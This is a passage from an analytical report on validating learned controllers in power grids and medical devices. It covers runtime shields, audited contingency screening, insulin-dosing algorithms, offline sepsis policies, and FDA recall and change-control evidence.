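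Stopping a car usually reduces the danger, but shutting down a power grid causes the blackout its operators were trying to prevent, and restarting it takes hours. The closest equivalent to a safe stop is load shedding, in which operators or relays cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. A Simplex design, in which a simple verified controller backs up the learned one, is still possible. For the voltage controller, the fallback could be a fixed rule that makes each solar inverter absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. But engineers have to show that this rule can handle the state the learned controller leaves the grid in.

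### Who acts on the output

How much harm a learned component can do depends largely on who acts on its output. Forecasts have the least direct control, because a person or a conventional program decides what to do with them, and operators hold spare generation to cover errors. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, already uses learned forecasting, as its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes. Its models predict how much energy the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, from two hours to a week ahead. Most of the forecast is an average over seven kinds of model, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

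Even forecasting is vulnerable to distribution shift. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report on transmission and distribution companies, that a data centre's demand depends on its computing work rather than the weather or the time of day. A model trained on years of weather and household demand therefore has little relevant data for predicting demand when a new data centre connects.

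Advice to operators is mostly at an earlier stage. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, draws on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators. It selects five uses based on their maturity and the industry's interest: forecasting renewable generation, assessing stability, sorting alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and managing congestion. The survey ended in early 2023, so it is a better guide to what operators wanted then than to what they use now.

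A newer project concerns topology control, which means switching lines and other equipment to redirect power. In July 2026 the trade magazine POWER reported that the US Department of Energy had funded Siemens Energy, a national laboratory, a university and the municipal utility in Orlando to build software that will rank switching options by risk. A person will review each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The award covers a first phase, in which the team will build a prototype and compare it with conventional calculations.

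Contingency screening decides which possible failures, or contingencies, get a full study. If the software wrongly dismisses one, the operator never finds out that the grid fails the N-1 rule. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a network of system operators, lists rapid contingency analysis as a potential research area. ERCOT also says it might use learned models to speed up real-time optimisation.

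In closed-loop control, software acts on the grid without waiting for approval. Grids have used conventional closed-loop controllers for decades, and at least one control room has tried learned voltage control. In 2020, Ruisheng Diao and colleagues reported installing a prototype at State Grid's Jiangsu subsidiary in China, where it exchanged data with the control system every five minutes. Their published results came from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, so they do not show that the prototype ran the grid unaided. ERCOT's list of learned models in use includes no controllers. PNNL, a US government laboratory, has studied learned emergency control in its HADREC project, but most public evidence on learned closed-loop control still comes from simulators.

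### A runtime shield in a simulated grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested whether a safety check, or shield, could make a learned topology controller reliable. The tests used Grid2Op, a simulator built for grid-control competitions. At each step, a trained network proposes either doing nothing or disconnecting one line, and the shield simulates the proposal one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its rating, the shield blocks the proposal and the controller does nothing.

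The full design adds a second level, in which the learned policy chooses broad switching goals and a lower layer carries them out under the shield. Malik trained the controllers on a 14-bus grid (a bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect). One test forced line outages on that grid, and another ran the controllers on a larger grid without retraining. Each run ended after 200 steps or when the grid collapsed.

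| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, forced outages | Learning alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Small grid, forced outages | Learning with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Small grid, forced outages | Two levels with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Learning alone | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Large grid | Safety rules alone | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
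| Large grid | Two levels, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Large grid | Two levels with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The gain is large on the small grid. Safety rules alone did badly there even without forced outages. Random actions filtered by the shield lasted 102 steps on average, compared with 164 for learning alone. On the large grid, every controller survived to the end and the full design's peak loading was only one percentage point below that of learning alone, so that test gives little reason to think the shield or the second level was needed. It is also unclear what "safety rules alone" means in that test, because Malik describes it as a learned policy with a veto in one place and as random choices with a veto in another.

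The 114% in the second row is an example of the problem of having no safe stop. Malik calls the shield a hard limit, yet lines still exceeded their ratings. The shield's fallback is to do nothing, which cannot relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded. The controller needed an action that would relieve the line, and the two-level design was apparently much better at finding one.

The shield also checks the wrong condition for a real control room. It tests whether any line would be overloaded now, so it would approve the two lines carrying 60 MW each, at 60% of their rating. Disconnecting a line to relieve a neighbour may pass the check while leaving the grid unable to survive another loss. A shield for the N-1 rule would have to simulate each possible single outage after every proposal, which takes far more computing.

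### A voltage controller that learns from corrections

Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, trained a controller for a small distribution network with 13 nodes, solar panels, batteries and capacitor banks (switchable devices that raise the voltage). The controller learns by trial and error, and a guidance module corrects it during training:

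1. The network proposes settings for the batteries and capacitors.
2. A power-flow calculation predicts the voltage at every node. If all are within 5% of normal, the settings go ahead.
3. If not, the module tries switching a nearby capacitor, then adjusts a battery's reactive power, then its active power, and keeps what helps.
4. The learner stores both the rejected settings and the corrected ones, with a lower score for the rejected ones.

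The module calculates a battery correction by dividing the excess voltage by the voltage change per kilovar of reactive power. If a node is at 107% of its normal voltage, the limit is 105%, and 100 kilovars moves the voltage by one percentage point, the module signals the battery to absorb 200 kilovars more.

Akter and Nazaripouya then turned the module off and ran each trained controller for 50 simulated days of 24 intervals.

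| Training method | Voltages outside limits | Largest deviation from normal | Power lost in the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error (PPO) | 2.82% | 7.5% | 11.0 kW |
| Trial and error (SAC) | 0.49% | 5.8% | 5.0 kW |
| SAC with an adjustable penalty for violations | 0.41% | 6.1% | 5.4 kW |
| Rule-based corrections | 0.36% | 5.7% | 5.6 kW |
| Penalty and guidance module | 0% | 4.9% | 4.4 kW |

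The combined method is the best of the five, but 50 days without a violation is a short record. By the rule of three, it supports a claim that violations occur on fewer than about 6% of days. The largest deviation was also only 0.11 percentage points inside the limit, and a voltage sensor with a 0.5% error could hide a violation several times as large as that margin.

The "human" in the title is the software module, so the experiment doesn't test how well operators would correct a learner. A person would be slower and would sometimes be wrong. All five controllers were learned, so the experiment shows which way of training works best on this network, but not whether any controller beats the fixed rules that inverters can already follow.

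### Limits built into the controller

Some physical limits can be built into the controller. Akter and Nazaripouya use projection, which replaces an impossible command with the nearest possible one. An inverter rated at 100 kilovolt-amperes can supply active power p and reactive power q only if p² + q² is at most 100². If the neural network outputs 80 for each, the apparent power would be about 113 kilovolt-amperes, so projection reduces both to about 70.7. The limit holds whatever the network has learned, because projection is applied to the network's output.

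Voltage limits are harder, because the voltage depends on the whole line and not on one device. The adjustable penalty handles them by changing the reward during training. After each update, the penalty weight λ becomes

λ + η × (c − ε)

where c is the average cost of recent violations, ε the amount the designers tolerate and η a small step size. The weight rises while violations persist. This is only pressure on an average, and the controller with the penalty but no guidance module still broke the limits 0.41% of the time.

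Stability can have a firmer guarantee. Let e be the voltage error at one inverter, X the change in voltage that one unit of reactive power causes, and u(e) the correction the network chooses. The next error is

e − X × u(e)

which is smaller than e whenever u(e)/e lies between 0 and 2/X. Designers can force the network to obey this by letting it output only a fraction between 0 and 1, which they then multiply by 2e/X. The error then shrinks at every step for any weights at all. Such a controller could even keep learning in service without a new stability proof.

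In 2021, Yuanyuan Shi, Guannan Qu and colleagues used a Lyapunov function to prove a guarantee of this kind for distribution networks with many inverters. In their simulations, the constrained controller reduced the penalty for voltage disturbances by more than 30% compared with a common linear rule, while ordinary trial-and-error learning often failed to stabilise the voltage.

The guarantee depends on X. Suppose the network chooses a fraction of 0.6, which turns an error of 1 into −0.2. If operators re-route the line and X doubles, the same fraction turns an error of 1 into −1.4, and the voltage swings grow. The voltage controller therefore needs different approved settings for each layout of the line, and prompt notice when the layout changes. Stability also doesn't guarantee the right voltage, which can settle too high once every inverter has reached its limit.

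### Screening with a random audit

The formula for the two parallel lines is also the standard quick way to screen outages. Software estimates the flow on every line after each possible outage and skips full studies of the outages that look safe. The estimate is linear and becomes less reliable when the grid is heavily loaded. A learned controller can make this worse by moving the grid into states that operators seldom used before.

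*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) proposes checking the quick estimate against a random sample every time. The software scores each outage with the linear formula, then runs full power-flow studies on a random sample of outages. It uses the results to find the highest cutoff for which the sample can support the claim that at most a chosen share of the outages scoring below it, say 15%, would overload a line. It studies every outage above the cutoff in full and skips the rest.

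The sample size follows from the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound for road testing. If more than 15% of the skipped outages were dangerous, the chance that 15 random ones would all be safe would be less than 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%. Fifteen safe results therefore give 90% confidence that at most 15% of the skipped outages are dangerous. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence requires 230 safe results.

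Conformal monitors assume that current inputs resemble their calibration data. Manoharan's method avoids this assumption by drawing its calibration sample from the grid's current state. If the linear estimate becomes useless, the software analyzes more outages and takes longer, but the guarantee still holds.

The table shows results for a model of the European grid with 1,354 buses, after a change in how the grid was run.

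| Way of choosing which outages to skip | Skipped outages that would overload a line | Share of outages studied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 33.5% | 1% |
| Linear formula with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold set from past data | 67.1% | almost none |
| Study the highest-scoring outages | 6.8% | 47% |
| Random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

The threshold set from past data failed, and this is the most important result for learned control, because a controller's old safety record would mislead in the same way. Manoharan also tested a change caused by a controller, a program that minimised cost and ignored possible outages. On a 300-bus grid, it raised the share of dangerous outages from 30% to 61%. With a threshold set from the earlier operating practice, 16.6% of skipped outages were dangerous, just over the 15% limit. The audit cut this to 4.3%, but the software had to study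 84% of the outages in full. The controller was a conventional optimiser, and a trained one has yet to be tested.

Even the best figures may be too weak for an operator bound by the N-1 rule, which tolerates no dangerous outage. On the 1,354-bus grid, about ten of the skipped outages (1.1%) would overload a line. Manoharan presents the method as a way to set priorities and suggests always studying a short list of the most serious outages. The method also covers only overloaded lines, not blackouts that spread through high voltage, as the Iberian one did.

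The audit's time savings matter more for many checks than for one. Each full study on the 300-bus grid takes about 12 milliseconds, so checking all 268 credible outages takes about 3 seconds, which the audit cuts to 0.8 seconds. North American rules require an assessment only every 30 minutes, but a topology controller might compare 1,000 switching options. Checking them all in full would take 54 minutes, compared with about 13 minutes using the audit.

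### Who stays responsible

NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards that grid companies must follow. *TOP-001-AB-6*, a version of one of these standards from Alberta's grid operator, AESO, takes effect in 2028. It requires each operator of a transmission facility to act to maintain reliability in its area, either directly or by issuing instructions, and to keep evidence such as logs and voice recordings. Software can recommend an action, but the duty remains with the transmission operator. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations likewise treats learned tools as support for human operators. The concerns it lists include how companies validate models, whether the data are sound, and whether operators come to rely on the tools too much.

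A grid tool is easier to validate than a pedestrian detector because engineers can compare its output with a power-flow study. They have to keep checking, however. ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously because the grid changes, sometimes very fast.

The power-flow study is only as accurate as its data, and ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. If a sensor or an intruder reports an open line as closed, the learned adviser and the program that checks it will both use an incorrect model of the grid. Similarly, a learned detector in a car can cause errors in both the controller and the safety switch.

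The blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows that operators can rely too much on even conventional software. The alarm system at an Ohio utility failed silently, and for over an hour its operators assumed that no alarms meant no problems while lines tripped. A learned adviser creates a similar risk if it is nearly always right. If it makes 40 recommendations per shift and 0.5% are bad, a reviewer sees an average of one bad recommendation every five shifts, and may have stopped looking carefully by then. CIGRE cites a warning from finance, where AI is already widespread, that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of what automated decisions do.

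Human review also takes time that operators may not have. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, summarises an alert from NERC about large computing loads such as data centres. NERC had observed these loads dropping off the grid, and significant oscillations, within seconds, which left "little or no room for real-time responses". The alert lists seven actions that companies must take on modelling, protection and control. People cannot approve every action during events this fast, so any learned component that handles them would need the same kind of assurance as a car's brakes.

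Stewart and colleagues would base the level of automation on an action's consequences. They suggest that a learned component may need a fallback and a manual mode for high-consequence actions, such as automatic protection, while a customer's energy report can tolerate more automation. They also note that no widespread regulation covers AI in the American electricity sector, although the EU's AI Act classes some grid safety components as high-risk. Smaller utilities usually buy finished products and have little power to make suppliers change them, so a utility may be responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

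### The case that operators check too little

Caution has drawbacks too, because the present method leaves most possibilities unexamined. Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told a US government meeting in July 2026 that plausible combinations of demand, generation and weather can number in the billions. "Today, we only analyze a few, which is crazy," Hamann said, according to POWER. ERCOT says it has to limit the scope of its studies because its real-time optimisation is so slow. Hamann's teams train models on grid data to estimate results directly, which Hamann says can be up to a thousand times faster.

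The argument is strongest when the learned model adds studies without replacing any. Suppose operators want to check 500 possible versions of the next hour on the 300-bus grid. Full studies would take 27 minutes, nearly the whole interval between assessments. A learned model could rank the 500 in seconds, and full studies of the worst 20 would take about a minute. If the ranking is poor, the operators lose about a minute but still have their usual study.

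Using the model to skip studies is riskier, because each error removes a check that operators would otherwise have made. The two uses are hard to separate, since much of the economic appeal of these tools is that they let existing lines carry more power. PJM wrote in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that realising the technology's potential would take time. If a utility starts to load its two lines above 100 MW in total because an adviser has found a switching plan for the loss of either one, the grid's N-1 security depends on that plan. Operators therefore need a full study of the plan before they raise the load, and another whenever the grid changes.

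## How does the problem change when the controlled system is a patient?

Equations for the human body are less accurate than those for a power grid. A dose of insulin that barely affects one person can make another unconscious, and its effect on the same person changes from day to day. The controller therefore has only a rough model of the patient, and a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

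### Sensor, algorithm and pump

In an automated insulin delivery system, an algorithm reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose that a pump delivers. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, trace most of the system's difficulties to two delays. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where levels lag behind those in the blood after meals and during exercise. The pump delivers insulin under the skin, where even rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and one to two hours to peak.

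Doctors usually want glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and judge a system by its time in range, the percentage of time glucose stays between those limits. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL at the start of a meal and rises by 2 mg/dL a minute. If the sensor shows a clear rise after 15 minutes and the pump responds at once, the insulin is only starting to act when glucose passes 180. Most systems are therefore hybrid, which means they adjust the background insulin automatically, and some add small corrections, but the patient still has to tell the system about meals.

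The delays also make it easy to give too much insulin. A patient at 200 mg/dL whose target is 130, and whose glucose falls by 50 for each unit of insulin, needs a correction of 1.4 units. Five minutes later the reading is still close to 200, because the insulin has not begun to work. An algorithm that ignored its earlier doses would give another 1.4 units every five minutes, reaching about 17 units within an hour, enough to kill the patient. Controllers therefore track the insulin still active and subtract it from each new correction.

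The most common commercial algorithms contain no neural network. One kind sets the dose from the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. Another, model predictive control, uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose under different sequences of doses. It delivers only the first dose of the best sequence, then recalculates at the next reading. In a randomised comparison that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite, patients spent 74.4% of the time in range with a personalised predictive controller and 63.7% with the simpler kind. The advantage depends on how well the model fits the patient.

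If the sensor fails, a pump can typically return to a background rate that a clinician set in advance. This is a better fallback than a grid has, because pumps ran at preset rates before automation. The patient still has to handle meals and notice trouble, and trouble is hard to notice while asleep.

### Why self-tuning needs limits

Clinicians often estimate how far one unit of insulin will lower a patient's glucose by dividing 1,800 by the patient's total daily insulin. The estimate is 100 mg/dL for someone who uses 18 units a day and 20 mg/dL for someone who uses 90, so a single fixed dosing rule cannot suit both. The effect also varies within one person. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) lists absorption through the skin, exercise, food and stress among the causes. These variations are a good medical reason for a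 system to adjust itself to its user.

The danger is that the system learns the wrong value for how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose. Suppose one unit really lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the system gives 1.4 units to lower it by 70. The patient then eats a small unannounced snack that raises glucose by 21. Glucose falls by only 49, so the system divides 49 by 1.4 and estimates that one unit lowers glucose by 35. The next time it tries to lower glucose by 70, it gives 2.0 units, which lower it by 100, overshooting the target by 30.

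For a wanted fall D, a true effect S and an assumed effect A, the overshoot is

D × (S/A − 1)

so it grows with the size of the correction as well as with the error. The table shows where glucose would end up if nothing else intervened, for a patient whose true value is 50 and whose target is 110.

| Assumed effect of one unit | Correcting from 180 mg/dL | Correcting from 250 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
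| 50 mg/dL (correct) | 1.4 units, ends at 110 | 2.8 units, ends at 110 |
| 40 mg/dL | 1.75 units, ends at about 93 | 3.5 units, ends at 75 |
| 35 mg/dL | 2.0 units, ends at 80 | 4.0 units, ends at 50 |
| 30 mg/dL | 2.3 units, ends at 63 | 4.7 units, ends at 17 |

An assumed value of 35 is dangerous after a large meal, though it looks tolerable if engineers check only the ordinary correction. To keep this patient's glucose above 70 in both cases, the system must not assume less than about 39. This limit does little harm if illness really does reduce the effect to 35. The system then gives slightly too little insulin for the large correction, and glucose ends at about 124 instead of 110.

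The control loop can undo part of an overshoot by withholding background insulin. At a background rate of one unit an hour, withholding the smaller correction's 0.6 excess units would take 36 minutes, and the pause takes effect as slowly as the insulin does. Engineers can therefore justify self-tuning most easily when it changes a few settings slowly, averages over many days, and stays within limits they have checked beforehand.

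### Neural networks that imitate a controller

Most neural networks tested on patients as insulin pump controllers are trained to imitate conventional controllers. At the University of Virginia, Boris Kovatchev's team trained a network to reproduce the team's own model predictive controller, which had already been tested in randomised trials. Fifteen adults took part in a comparison of the two controllers, according to UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. The protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), assigned each participant to use both controllers in random order under supervision in a hotel, with time in the target glucose range measured over 18 hours.

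Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report 86.1% of time in range with the network and 87.5% with the controller it imitates, a difference of 15 minutes over 18 hours. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% with the network and 1.8% with the controller. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which could let it run on the pump itself.

Imitation makes the network easier to assure, as it did for the cruising-altitude network from Collins Aerospace, because engineers can compare it with the original on as many glucose histories as they like. But a good copy also repeats the original's mistakes. The trial was much too short to measure rare harm. Fifteen people used each controller for 18 hours, a total of 270 hours per controller. By the rule of three, even if no severe low glucose had occurred in that time, the trial would show only that it occurs less than once in 90 hours, which still allows a dangerously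 high rate.

The same university's AIDANET system goes further by running without meal announcements. For *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), researchers shrank its network to run on existing hardware, then had six adults spend a week on it and a week on their usual treatment. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* that the network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. They also report that, on recorded data, 99% of its small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the earlier version's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70.

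A difference of 0.0317 units would move the example patient's glucose by less than 2 mg/dL. But if the pump doses every five minutes, errors of that size in the same direction would add up to 0.38 units in an hour, or 19 mg/dL. The 99% figure does not show whether successive errors point the same way, or how large the errors are in the remaining 1% of doses, which would be about three doses a day at that rate.

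The six adults spent 67.7% of the time in range without meal announcements and 70.5% when they pressed a simplified meal button. With so few people over so short a time, this difference could easily be chance. Dropping meal announcements also does not require a neural network. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a camp where 16 adolescents used open-source software in three modes, one without announcements, and averaged 79.9% to 83.3% of the time in range across the modes. They were younger and lived under supervision, so the higher figures do not show that their software is better. A 40-person trial of AIDANET at home, with and without meal announcements, was recruiting in April 2026, according to Decentrialz's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET*.

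### Dosing advice that adapts every week

None of these trials isolates the benefit of adaptation. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery* (2022) tested a pump whose algorithm retuned itself weekly from the patient's data. The comparison pump lacked the automated controller, so any benefit could have come from the automation. The paper concluded that the adaptation needed further refinement.

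Kobayati and colleagues at McGill University ran a cleaner test in people who inject insulin several times a day instead of using a pump. They randomly assigned 84 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes to one of two versions of a phone app for 12 weeks. Both versions calculated mealtime doses, but one also had an algorithm that analyzed the past week's glucose readings and recommended new settings for background and mealtime insulin.

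The main measure was HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average glucose over the past two to three months. It fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the adaptive version and from 8.6% to 8.5% with the fixed one. It fell 0.40 percentage points more in the adaptive group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.75. HbA1c rose by at least half a percentage point in 2% of the adaptive group and 21% of the fixed group.

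The result is encouraging but not settled. The interval nearly reaches zero, the participants knew which version they had, and the glucose sensors showed no difference in time in range. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect a difference and that its first-generation sensors were less accurate than newer ones. No participant had a severe low, but the 42 people in the adaptive group were followed for just under ten patient-years in total, so the data are consistent with a rate of up to about one severe episode per person every three years.

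As a safeguard, a member of the clinical team had to review any setting that had changed by more than 30% since the start or since the last approval. A similar limit on the correction dose in the earlier example would hold the dose to 1.82 units and the overshoot to 21 mg/dL. The team reviewed 50 such changes and approved all of them unaltered. It is unclear from the trial whether the algorithm made no bad large changes or the reviewers did not recognise them. Patients were more sceptical and overrode 41 of the 504 weekly recommendations.

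Rodrigues and colleagues describe similar agreement in a Chinese trial of a learned dosing adviser for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Doctors adopted 98.9% of its recommendations, and patients' glucose was in range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% when senior endocrinologists set the doses. The high adoption rate is good evidence that the advice looks reasonable, but doctors who accept nearly everything are a weak safeguard against the rare wrong recommendation.

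### A dosing policy trained in a simulator

Copying a controller cannot produce a much better one, so some researchers train controllers by trial and error instead. They use simulated patients because doing this from scratch on real ones would be unethical. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network that sets the dose from the last hour of glucose readings, without meal announcements.

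Training can go wrong if the reward, the score that the network learns to maximise, is badly designed. A simulated run ends early if the patient reaches an emergency, so if every step earned a penalty, the controller could reduce its total penalty by causing an emergency quickly. Zhao and colleagues therefore made every reward positive, with the highest at a glucose level of about 112.5 mg/dL. They also added a separate module that adjusts each dose according to the current glucose and its trend.

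The median time in range was 87.45%, with no severe lows. The Virginia controllers reached almost the same figure in people, but the two results are not comparable because a simulator contains only the variation its designers gave it. A real insulin tube can kink, for example. The controller then keeps raising the commanded dose as glucose climbs, and after the patient replaces the tube, the controller may resume at a dose that is too high. The safety module would not help much, since it reads the same sensor and does not measure how much insulin reached the body. Simulation can easily rule out a bad controller, but a good simulated result justifies only a cautious human trial.

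### Treatment policies judged on past records

For septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure, no simulator is good enough to train on, so researchers use hospital records. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the best-known example, the AI Clinician. It learned from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions, and the team tested it on about 79,000 others. Every four hours it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The team estimated that its policy would do better than the doctors had. Patients whose doses happened to be close to its recommendations were the least likely to die.

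Nobody in those records received the policy's treatment on purpose, so its value has to be estimated from patients who received it by coincidence. The usual method multiplies each patient's outcome by

π(a₁)/μ(a₁) × π(a₂)/μ(a₂) × …

where π is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment at each step and μ the probability that the doctors would. It is the same correction that testers apply when they make rare traffic events common in simulation.

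The difficulty comes from the number of steps, since three days of treatment involve 18 decisions, one every four hours. If doctors chose the policy's preferred option half the time, independently at each step, one patient in 262,144 would have received it every time. A data set of 79,000 admissions would probably contain no such patient. Researchers can let the policy sometimes make other choices, which gives more patients some weight in the evaluation, but then they are evaluating a different policy.

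Even unlimited records would leave a second problem, because doctors see things that they do not record. Suppose 200 patients look identical in the data, but half of them are visibly sicker at the bedside. Whatever the dose, 40% of the sicker half and 10% of the others will die. Doctors give a high dose to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others. In the records, 34% of the high-dose patients die and only 16% of the low-dose ones. A learner would conclude that the low dose halves the death rate, though the dose makes no difference. Omer Gottesman and colleagues examined policies of this kind and found some that recommended very little treatment for the sickest patients, probably for a related reason. Nearly all of those patients had been treated aggressively and many had died, so the data contained few examples of what happens without treatment.

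One safeguard is to keep the learned policy close to what doctors do. Zhao and colleagues cite a sepsis policy by Peng and colleagues that could choose only treatments that doctors had given to more than 1% of the 300 most similar patients. This limit prevents wild extrapolation but also rules out most of the improvement a learner might find.

Narrowing the question also helps, because learning a single decision avoids most of the multiplication problem. In 2025, Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide only when to add one drug, vasopressin. Their rule would have started it in 87% of patients, while doctors had started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an odds ratio of 0.81 after adjustment for recorded differences. The adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences, so the finding is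 a good reason to run a randomized trial of the rule, but not yet to give the drug to nearly three times as many patients.

### Recalls and missing studies

Many learned medical devices on the market have not been tested in a randomised trial. In the United States, most reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one and usually needs no new clinical trial. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 devices. For 505 of them the documents reported a clinical performance study, for 218 they stated that there was none, and for 180 they gave no information. Only 12 of the studies were randomised.

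Two studies have examined whether the devices without such evidence are recalled more often. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a removal from the market.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Devices examined | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Link with missing clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

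*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recall events across 60 AI-enabled devices, 109 of them for wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That timing suggests that many of the faults were present at clearance and that a trial might have found them.

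*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about the link between missing clinical studies and recalls. After adjustment for other differences between devices, a typical device's estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Hardware was the strongest factor, with 29 recalls among 239 products that combine software with a physical device and 14 among 664 software-only products. Some of the apparent effect of missing studies may therefore come from the kind of product. The data include only 43 recalls, too few to firmly establish or rule out a link.

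Ren and colleagues also found that use problems, such as operating a device in ways its maker did not expect, were associated with a higher risk of recall. For a learned component, such a problem can be use outside its operational domain, on patients or scanners unlike those in the tests, even though every part works as built.

### Decline that nobody reports

A low recall rate is reassuring only if someone would notice a failing device. Recalls and incident reports work well for a leaking pump, where one event in one patient is enough to show the fault, but badly for a model that slowly gets worse.

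Suppose a program that warns of sepsis used to catch 80% of cases and now catches 70%. A hospital with 50 cases a year would see about 15 misses instead of 10, and chance alone often moves the yearly count by three. Each extra miss also looks just like the expected ones. Across 1,000 cases, misses would rise from 200 to 300, an unmistakable change, but the reports arrive one patient at a time and nobody is obliged to add them up.

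*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse events reported to the FDA for 823 devices with learned components. The reviewers judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing these products, in part because a gradual shift in the data or in performance does not qualify as a reportable adverse event.

Afdideh and colleagues propose that makers monitor for such shifts themselves. Their software compares each new batch of patients with a reference group on 34 measurements, tests every retrained model against fixed limits, and returns one of four decisions, from approval to rejection. A separate alarm covers the version already in use. In a test on sepsis data from two hospitals, the comparison raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital and recognised every batch from the other hospital once batches reached 500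 patients.

Two hospitals may differ much more than one hospital does from year to year, so slow decline would be harder to detect. The comparison also examines only the patients' measurements, so the score would not change if a new treatment changed which patients fall ill but their measurements stayed the same. In one constructed scenario, corrupted data made both the new model and the released one fail. The software rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the released one, but it had no third model to offer, so a hospital would need a way to work without any model.

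### Changes approved in advance

A maker that finds a decline must be able to correct it. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets the maker carry out changes approved with the device without a new submission. The FDA finalised its recommendations for these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. For the insulin pump's dosing network, the three parts of a plan might read as follows.

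1. Planned modifications. The maker will retrain the network on data from more patients, with the same inputs and the same maximum dose.
2. Methodology. Each new version must match the authorised one on recorded cases from patients outside the training data. A verifier must also prove that it gives no insulin when glucose is low and falling.
3. Impact assessment. The maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, such as better control for teenagers and a possible loss of accuracy for older adults.

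Dosing for pregnant patients would be a new use outside this plan, and the maker would have to go back to the FDA.

A published example is Fibresolve, which helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, describe the one change they made under the system's plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the system falls back on version 1 if any is missing.

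They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required them to show that version 2 was not worse by 10 percentage points or more.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

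Version 2 passed easily, though the gain in the first row is only three patients. The margin is generous, and the version it is measured from matters. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the framework as comparing each update with the originally authorised version. If each version only had to come close to its predecessor, five updates could each lose 3 points, 15 in total, without failing the test.

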